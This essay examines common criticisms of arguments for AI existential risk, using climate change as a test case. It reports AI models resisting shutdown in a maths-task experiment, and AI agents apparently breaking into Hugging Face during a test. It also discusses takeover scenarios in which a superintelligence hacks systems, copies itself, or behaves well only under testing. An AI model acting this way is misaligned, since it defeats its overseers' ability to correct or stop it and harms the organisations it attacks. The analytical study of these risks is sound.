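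The history counts against the simplest version of the charge, that the worry about superintelligence was invented to sell chatbots. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander answered the writer Ted Chiang, who had treated the worry as a product of Silicon Valley. Alexander recounted that the theory came from Nick Bostrom at Oxford and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that philosophers and scientists endorsed it before technology tycoons did. This doesn't explain why companies repeat the worry now, because a company can make use of a belief that others sincerely hold.

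Many people in the industry also gain by downplaying the danger. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, compares them to fossil-fuel companies, which ignored the risk to the climate because that was profitable. He writes that technology lobbyists have blocked or weakened legislation in many countries. A company could easily warn about extinction in general while resisting any particular rule.

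The events of July 2026 are some evidence against the marketing theory, since news that a company's agents have broken into another business seems unlikely to attract customers. A critic could reply that the break-in advertised how capable the agents were, but if he would also have called silence a cover-up, his theory fits whatever the company does. A company's lobbying on particular bills is a more useful test. The critic is probably right about a company's speeches if it opposes every binding rule that would cost it money, and probably wrong if it supports rules that would hurt it more than its rivals.

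### Motives for playing the danger down

Seth Baum's *October Newsletter* (2018) announced two papers about scepticism and misinformation on superintelligence. In the first, he asked whether people might use scepticism as a political tool. The tobacco industry had done so from the 1950s, encouraging doubt about the link between tobacco and cancer to avoid regulation, and fossil-fuel companies later did the same with global warming. Baum thought the strategy might work even better for AI, because many of the experts on its dangers are the people building it.

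He had found only hints of this by 2018. Sceptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, most of them seemed honest, and only two of 45 projects to build AGI dismissed the risks. He also foresaw that companies might do the opposite and express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment.

The second paper recommended stopping misinformation about superintelligence before it spreads, because it is hard to correct afterwards. This makes sense for a false report of what somebody said, but it is riskier for a disputed forecast, because calling a forecast misinformation assumes it is wrong.

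Baum suspected that AI researchers might play the danger down to protect their field. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suspect them of exaggerating it, because people who believe that AI can change the world are the ones who become AI researchers. Both suspicions are plausible, and they are about the same people. For most biases that somebody can allege, an opponent can allege an opposite one:

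| Who | Possible reason to exaggerate | Possible reason to play down |
|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | Grants go to serious problems | Colleagues dislike alarmists |
| AI executives | A dangerous product sounds powerful | Regulation costs money |
| AI researchers | The field attracts people who expect AI to change the world | Restrictions would get in the way of their work |
| People who study catastrophes | Donors don't pay for work on small risks | Wild claims would cost them their credibility |

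You can't tell from a list like this which bias is bigger without forecasts that somebody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a few elections would expose a biased group of election forecasters, whereas AI extinction offers no such test. They admit in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who use high estimates to justify restricting freedom. That is a good reason to examine the high estimates first, but it doesn't show that they are too high.

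### "Nobody knows, so go ahead"

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology. He wrote that nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that neither Yudkowsky nor OpenAI's Sam Altman can foresee those of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility, and he advised that we "take the plunge".

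Alexander called it the safe uncertainty fallacy to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Not knowing what to expect from it wouldn't reassure anyone.

Alexander considered three readings of Cowen's argument. The first is that things so rarely kill humanity that only strong evidence should worry us. Alexander replied that people can choose different base rates. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have failed to kill everyone, but in about a dozen cases a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor. The second count is generous to Alexander, since most of those predecessors evolved into their successors, but choosing either count requires an argument. The second reading is that extinction is only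 one of a hundred possible outcomes. But you can make its share as small as you like by inventing more outcomes. Finally, Cowen might mean that we should treat anything unproven as having no chance of happening. In response, Alexander recalled doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

Alexander's own rule is to give a 50% probability to a statement you know nothing about. This has much the same fault as counting outcomes. If you know nothing about AI, you would give extinction 50% when the only possibilities listed are extinction and survival, but 1% when it is one of a hundred. You need some knowledge of AI to prefer one list to the other.

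He also left out part of Cowen's argument, as he had with Acemoglu's. Cowen expected AI to cause great upheaval but favored going ahead because he thought the calm of recent decades was ending anyway, so nobody could choose "ongoing stasis". He thought AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and that if Americans waited, they might get a Chinese version instead. Cowen also supported work on alignment, which tries to make AI do what people intend, and had funded some of it. The starship example doesn't address these points, because nobody expected to benefit from the starship or had to decide whether to build it.

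But Cowen is agnostic about only some of AI's effects. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects, nobody can foresee that the good will outweigh the bad, or that waiting for China would be worse. The printing press looks like a good bet because we know how it turned out. Fossil fuels, his other example, brought both great wealth and global warming. Nobody foresaw the warming at the start, but once physicists had a specific reason to expect it, "nobody can foresee these things" was no longer a good answer.

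### When uncertainty raises the expected damage

The climate version of the argument is that governments should wait because nobody knows how much the planet will warm. Simple arithmetic supports the opposite conclusion.

Suppose damage equals the square of the warming in degrees. If warming is certain to be 3 degrees, the damage is 9. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 5 degrees, the average warming is still 3, but the damage is either 1 or 25, which averages 13. In general, the expected damage is the square of the average warming (here 9) plus the variance (here 4), a measure of how spread out the possibilities are.

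The result depends on damage growing faster than warming. If damage were proportional to warming, it would average 3 in both cases. If it grew as the square root, the certain case would give about 1.73 and the uncertain one about 1.62, so uncertainty would reduce the expected damage. The result also depends on the average warming staying the same. Someone who was sure of 3 degrees and now thinks 1 and 3 are equally likely should lower his expected damage from 9 to 5.

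Climate damage plausibly grows faster than warming, because a sea wall that holds at one degree may fail at three. Some harms from AI might behave this way as capabilities grow, but nobody has measured how harm changes with capability. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so if you think its probability is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the case for acting is the same as if you were sure it was 10%.

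When people face the same risk repeatedly, uncertainty about its size can make the total risk smaller. A known risk of 10% in each of ten decades adds up to a 65% chance of catastrophe. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% in every decade or 19% in every decade, the total is only about 49%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is low throughout.

Uncertainty is a problem for people who are sure that the risk is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's warning that when a risk is improbable but very serious, doubts about the assessment itself often dominate. If a calculation gives a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. The same kind of doubt should lower a very high estimate. If someone's argument implies a 90% chance of extinction, but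 they think the argument is only 50% likely to be sound and would otherwise say 1%, their overall estimate should be about 45%.

### What a forecast needs before governments can use it

Narayanan and Kapoor, who later argued that AI is a normal technology, don't conclude from the uncertainty that AI is safe. Their point is about governments, which they think should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that relies on a probability has to be able to explain where it came from. They accept three kinds of explanation:

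- A reference class, such as the past accidents that insurers use to price car insurance.
- A reliable theory of how the outcome comes about.
- A forecaster's record on similar questions.

Asteroid risk passes because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests also help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction fails all three tests, because nothing like it has happened, nobody has a theory of how technology and governments will develop, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting AI extinction.

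Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction vary a lot. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of this happening by 2100, while the median for forecasters with excellent records was 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The differences matter because even a 1% chance of losing billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development, while a 0.01% chance might not.

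Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could catch a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another. It takes that many because so few of the events are rare. If you asked both about 1,000 one-in-a-million events, the second would expect about ten to happen, and probably none would. If the events are independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of none happening would be about 1 in 23,000, so you would soon catch him. It is still doubtful whether you could learn anything about his AI forecast from his habit with those events.

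Temperature projections for a given level of emissions meet their standard fairly well, since they rest on known physics and have a good track record. A reader of the essay noted that climate policy has a clear baseline, the future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

Estimates of the probability that warming will destroy civilisation fail Narayanan and Kapoor's standard for much the same reasons as estimates for AI extinction. There are no past cases, no tested theory that includes war and migration, and no forecasters with a relevant record. But governments don't need such an estimate to act on climate change, because the ordinary damage from warming already justifies a good deal of action. The standard therefore wouldn't make us ignore climate change. Like Cowen's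 demand for a model, it identifies a real difference between the two cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection is only partly fair, since you can know that seat belts make driving safer without knowing your chance of a crash. But you do need evidence about seat belts, and Narayanan and Kapoor left their evidence about restrictions for a later essay. The same reader thought policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

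Bengio agrees that nobody has models of AI risk like those of the climate, and that experts' probabilities are not enough on their own to drive policy, but he still counts these probabilities as evidence. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of harm on the scale of extinction. Bengio would trust this estimate roughly as much as economists' long-term predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in such surveys, because the researchers who answer may differ from those who don't.

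Bengio relies more on an argument without numbers, which is that companies are trying to build machines smarter than people and nobody knows how to make sure such machines would do what their makers intend. He therefore wants very strong evidence of safety before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about, while Narayanan and Kapoor want strong evidence of danger before governments restrict anyone. Governments already use both rules. They require a company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, but they usually let companies release new software without such evidence.

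## How to aim a criticism at one claim

Bengio's argument without numbers combines a claim about what companies are trying to build with a claim about control. A critic who thinks the companies will fail needs evidence about the limits of AI research, while one who thinks the machines will be easy to control needs evidence about controlling them. Someone who just says he doesn't believe in AI doom could mean either, so others can't tell what evidence would answer him.

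You can write a targeted criticism in six steps:

1. Split the concern into separate claims.
2. Choose one claim to deny.
3. Quote a person who holds it.
4. Say what you would expect to see if the claim were false.
5. Put climate change in place of AI and check whether your reasoning still looks sound.
6. Conclude only what the failure of that one claim would support.

Quoting a real person makes it harder to refute a claim nobody has made. Saying in advance what you expect to see gives your opponent a fair chance to prove you wrong. People often skip the last step and conclude from a fault in one claim about AI that the whole subject deserves no attention.

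### Carlsmith's six claims

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a convenient example because it splits one concern into six claims, though its figures are now old. The concern is that people will build capable AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. The claims cover the years up to 2070, and Carlsmith gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

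| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
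| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. A critic who thinks one of the 40% figures should be 10%, and accepts the others, gets about 1.3%.

The total is the same whichever 40% she cuts, but the criticisms differ. She would cut claim 3 if she thinks safe systems are not much harder to build, and claim 5 if she thinks people would contain the damage. The first four claims together give a 13.5% chance of damage above a trillion dollars, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Cutting claim 3 lowers that chance to about 3.4%, but cutting claim 5 doesn't change it, so refuting only claim 5 doesn't show that AI is nothing to worry about.

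If she chooses claim 5, she should quote Carlsmith, who wrote that it was not "a foregone conclusion" that trillion-dollar damage would grow into a takeover. Quoting him stops her from attacking the view that a takeover is inevitable, which he didn't hold.

The critic then has to say what she expects to see. Carlsmith describes a world in which AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure, and people contain the damage with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He points out that several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and that people have so far avoided cloning humans. If the critic is right, failures should stop getting worse once people start responding to them. If they keep getting worse anyway, she is probably wrong. The attack on Hugging Face is only one case, so it can't show a trend in either direction.

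The climate version of her criticism is that warming may do trillions of dollars of damage without permanently disempowering humanity. Most people who worry about the climate would accept that, so her reasoning passes the test.

Critics can also split the claims more finely than Carlsmith did. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises to its own list of claims. One of these is that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This claim is easier to test than any of Carlsmith's six premises, because researchers can check how well a system distinguishes training from use.

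### Why a long chain can understate the risk

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the six claims. The total could rise without any change of mind about whether the systems are safe. Companies now build and use AI agents, so someone making the estimate today might put claims 1 and 2 at 95% each, which alone would raise the total from 5% to about 9%.

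He was never very confident in the exact number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The critic's 1.3% is within both ranges.

Another criticism, that the catastrophe probably won't happen because six things all have to go wrong, doesn't target any one claim. The same reasoning can make an almost certain prediction look doubtful. For example, the prediction that the world will be warmer in 2050 than it was in 2000 can also be split into six claims: people keep burning fossil fuels, carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat, no string of huge volcanic eruptions cools the planet, nobody blocks out the sunlight, the sun doesn't dim, and no machine removes the carbon dioxide in time. If you are too cautious to give any of these more than 90%, multiplying the probabilities gives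 at most 53%.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses it along with two other ways a chain can mislead. People find it hard to imagine the earlier claims having come true, so they set the later probabilities too low. The conclusion could also be true even if one premise is false, for example because somebody builds a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than for profit. If his figures are right, his 5% is therefore a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, and he thought he would add a percentage point or two for other routes.

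To check whether the argument's length affected the answer, he rewrote it with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The answer was again about 5%, but he admitted that this wasn't much of a check, since he had got used to thinking about the longer version. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide how many things have to be true for its conclusion to hold.

According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), several researchers think people misread the case for catastrophic risk as a single story. They prefer a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show the separate ways a system can fail. If three independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance, the total chance is about 14%. A critic who rules out one route lowers it to just under 10%. To bring it close to zero, she has to refute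 all three or a claim they all depend on.

### Thorstad on runaway self-improvement

Unlike Carlsmith's argument, an older argument for AI risk from Bostrom and Yudkowsky relies on the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) attacks this claim and very little else. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines have something worth calling general intelligence and that it may approach the human level.

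He also takes care to say what its defenders believe. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that anything like this will happen:

- Such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s it was less than one.
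- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instant and leaves the rest alone, the whole process is only ten times faster.
- Computers need energy, factories and raw materials, and transistors can't shrink much below the size of atoms.
- Performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, linear gains.

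The demand for extraordinary evidence applies to any surprising claim, so it sets the starting odds but provides no information about AI. The other four are claims about how research and computers work, which people can check.

Thorstad also warns against projecting rapid growth forwards. A well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would reach infinity by 2026. He is right that rapid growth usually levels off, but the climate test shows that this isn't enough to rule out danger. Emissions could stop growing and still do terrible damage, because the damage depends on the level they reach. AI could likewise stop improving at a level well above ours. Thorstad denies only that the growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, so this objection applies only to readers who take him to have shown that AI can't become dangerous.

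The best reply is probably about bottlenecks. According to a post summarising the paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, better algorithms have made AI experiments and training runs more efficient. If this continues, researchers could do more and more with the same computers, which would gradually ease the bottleneck.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what would have to be true for progress to keep accelerating. They hold the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed, and ask what happens when algorithms get 1% better. This changes the pace of further improvement in two ways. It makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, so that they can do more of the research. Progress accelerates without outside help if

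*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the direct percentage change in the pace, *b* is the percentage gain in AI capability, and *c* is the percentage by which each 1% of extra capability raises the pace. Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The total is 0.9, so growth slows down and fizzles out. If AI systems become more useful to researchers and *c* rises to 0.75, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. (These values are invented.)

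Using real data, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for AI progress to accelerate itself, a one-point gain on a standard index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. Thorstad's doubts were therefore still reasonable in September 2026, but the estimate had been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Even such an acceleration would not establish the singularity hypothesis, because they expect the effects to change over time, and the acceleration could stop.

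Other recent work leaves the question open too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Thorstad and agrees that sustained growth of the kind Bostrom described is a strong assumption, since growth in nature usually flattens into an S-shaped curve. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), eleven researchers mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned limits on data. Two thought the hard part would be telling good research ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce plenty of ideas. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the existing data as weak and recommends targeted experiments. A reader suggested studying the real tasks that AI would have to take over, and whether AI is getting better at what makes them hard, such as learning from very few examples.

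Thorstad says which arguments for AI risk would survive his criticism of the singularity hypothesis. He praises Carlsmith and others for trying to do without the hypothesis, but thinks this leaves them with more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, so it is harder to see how one system would take over the world. If it has only ordinary powers such as hacking, money and influence, they have to explain how it could use these to defeat humanity permanently, and he thinks Carlsmith didn't argue for this in enough detail. A distant danger is also less urgent. His criticism therefore doesn't refute the case for slower losses of control, and it hardly applies to the risk of people using AI to build weapons.

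### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) denies a different claim, that once AI can do something, the world will quickly change to match. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and people have to learn to use them and reorganise their work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, since owners had to redesign the whole building around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill.

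If they are right, we should see a wide gap between what AI systems can do in tests and how much of the world's work those systems do. If hospitals and courts handed over important decisions to AI within a year or two of each new model, that would be strong evidence against their view.

The best reply is that an AI system can do harm before customers adopt it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. AI companies can also adopt their own products much faster than anyone else does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving AI software, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, and they think the narrow ones could advance quickly while everyday life changes slowly. But their paper also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since it notes that companies might keep human researchers even after AI could do the same work at the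 same cost, and that politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially.

Coal spread around the world slowly and still warmed the planet, but the slow spread gave people more time to respond. Slow diffusion of AI would likewise be a reason to think there is time to correct mistakes, which is mostly what Narayanan and Kapoor want it to show. It would not reduce any danger from systems inside AI companies, from a few malicious users, or from harm that builds up gradually.

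### Blaming human frailty

Besides the distraction argument, Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed two other popular criticisms. One is that the danger comes from people. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey attributed the risks to "the natural stupidity of believing the hype", and others blame recklessness, greed or careless regulation. The full argument is that AI can threaten humanity only through such human failings, and we already have good reasons to reduce them, so we have little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

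Some such dangers probably don't require a human failing. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and sensibly, but whose results become dangerous when somebody combines them. A defender can reply that combining them carelessly was also a failing. But if he says this about every example, he is only saying that people cause the harm that technology does, which doesn't help us decide what to do about AI.

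The climate version of the argument shows another flaw. Short-sightedness and greed contribute to global warming, and we have always had good reasons to be less greedy, but that doesn't mean nobody needed to study the climate. A wise and generous factory owner in 1850 would still have burned coal, because he wouldn't have known that it warmed the climate. To find out which human failings are dangerous, somebody has to study the disasters they might lead to. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about AI.

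Even if careless testing gave OpenAI's agents the chance to attack Hugging Face, METR's questions about why they did it still need answers.

The argument from frailty is about which work to fund. Even if it succeeded, it would not change the size of the risk, so a critic can't use it to show that catastrophe is unlikely.

### Checkpoints and the off switch

The other criticism is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would want to keep us alive because it would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until machines ran the whole economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

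People have also had plenty of chances to stop global warming. Each decision about whether to build a coal-fired power station was one, and they usually chose to build it. Having a chance to prevent something is therefore a poor reason to expect that people will. The argument does support the conclusion that catastrophe is avoidable, but many people who worry about AI already believe that. The 2023 call for a six-month pause would have been pointless otherwise.

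Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are hopeless, because a superintelligence could hack into what it needed, copy itself to other machines, and make itself too important to switch off. Much of this follows from defining a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that such a thing is possible. They take more seriously the possibility of deciding not to build one. That would require people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and competing companies to agree to hold back. No leading company joined the pause in 2023, which is some evidence of how hard agreement is, but companies might act differently after a serious accident.

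In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines only the last checkpoint, the claim that we couldn't easily shut down a misbehaving system. People who worry about AI often make this claim, and he asks what evidence supports it.

One argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so almost any AI will try to stay on. Thorstad replies that an AI may have several goals, and some of them, such as respecting what people want, could count against resisting shutdown. He also points out that the relevant cases are those where the AI's actions would cause an existential catastrophe, which would get in the way of many goals.

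The other argument relies on experiments. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when they told it that this instruction took priority over every other. A team at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when they explained how to comply.

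Thorstad concludes that this is very weak evidence about catastrophes. It is one study of one harmless task, and most of the trouble came from a single model. He claims only that people who say an advanced AI would be difficult to shut down need more evidence, not that he has shown it would be easy.

A defender could reply that even 2% is a lot if a company runs millions of copies, and that shutting a system down requires somebody to notice a problem. A month after Thorstad's paper, agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face for days. This wasn't a case of resisting shutdown, but it makes it harder to answer confidently Schmidt's question about whether people would notice. Even if Thorstad's criticism succeeded completely, it would not rule out cases in which nobody notices in time or the people in charge want to keep the system running.

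### Arguments for concern that cover too much

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the usual case for AI risk would also apply to corporations. With a blank in place of AI, the case is roughly that ___ pursue goals, can do far more than any one person, and don't want quite what we want, so they will probably cause a catastrophe. All of this except the conclusion seems true of large companies.

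Carlsmith had discussed companies briefly in a footnote the year before. He thought that human abilities limit a company and human values partly guide it, whereas neither would have to be true of a company with no people in it. That is a relevant difference, and adding it makes the case for AI risk better. It also gives critics something to test, since AI systems learn from human writing and might pick up some human values along the way. (Some readers will think of the oil companies and decide that the conclusion about corporations wasn't so silly.)

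People also say that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies action. The same argument applies equally to supervolcanoes, hostile aliens and physics experiments that might destroy the Earth. Worse, it can justify opposite actions. There is a small chance that AI will kill everyone, and a small chance that only AI could stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, so we would have to both stop AI and speed it up. Likewise, there is a small chance that warming will end civilisation, and a small chance that cutting emissions too fast will start a ruinous war.

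Anyone who uses the argument has to say how much a particular action would reduce the risk. With a world population of 8 billion, lowering a 5% risk of extinction to 4.9% would save 8 million lives on average, while eliminating a one-in-a-million risk would save 8,000. The reply that AI risk isn't small is therefore much better than the original argument, but it needs evidence for the 5%.

The most common arguments for concern may be too general in another way. *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development* distinguishes general arguments, such as "AI will have a huge effect on the future, so we should try to shape it", from arguments that describe a particular disaster. It argues that the general ones are stronger, and that critics who point to disagreement about the details have answered only the specific ones. This is fair, but a commenter objected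 that a general argument doesn't show which work should come first. In his example, a safety researcher called Alice convinces Bob that AI will be very important, and Bob starts to worry about racial discrimination and military AI. Alice then gets him to work on making AI learn from human feedback, although she has given him no reason to put that first. Similarly, to know what to do about climate change, you have to know about greenhouse gases, not just that people have somehow messed up the climate.

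The last problem is that a worry may survive because it is hard to study. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He suggested that this is because, when you first hear about a possible threat to humanity, you might reasonably give it something like a 10% chance. If you could then study it properly, there would be about a 90% chance that you would end up less worried. Climate change is much easier to study than AI risk.

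Suppose there are five independent risks, each with a 10% chance of being real, and you can study only four of them. There is about a 66% chance that all four turn out to be false alarms. The fifth would then top your list even though you have learned nothing about it and its probability is still 10%, so its place there is no evidence that it is real.

Garfinkel didn't think this made the worry irrational. A 10% chance still matters, and a person can expect to become less worried if she ever understands the risk while admitting that she might become much more worried. But her view then depends heavily on her starting estimate. He thought that some people start near 50% and wait for evidence to lower their estimate, while he and others start low and wait for an argument to raise it. Two such people could agree about every experiment and still disagree about the risk.

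### A vague dismissal, rewritten

Here is a dismissal of a familiar kind:

> The AI apocalypse is science fiction. If a machine ever got out of hand, somebody would just pull the plug.

The climate version is that if warming ever got out of hand, somebody would just switch off the power stations. Power stations don't resist being switched off. They keep running because people want the electricity. So the critic has to separate what the machine would do from what its owners would do, and claim only what he has evidence for:

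> Swoboda and colleagues write that a superintelligence "would anticipate human attempts to shut it down" and take countermeasures. I doubt that advanced AI systems will resist a clear request to shut down. In the tests so far, some leading models kept working after a warning, but they stopped doing so when researchers explained exactly what to do. I will withdraw my claim if independent teams find that more capable models keep resisting after clear instructions, and in work that matters more than maths problems. If I am right, people will be able to stop a misbehaving system once they know about it and want to stop it, but they may not find out in time. My claim also doesn't cover people who use AI to do harm on purpose.

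The weakest part of this is probably the step from today's models to a superintelligence, which might behave well in every test and resist only when it mattered. An opponent who raises this objection is at least disputing the claim the critic made, and the two can try to design a test that the system wouldn't recognise as a test.
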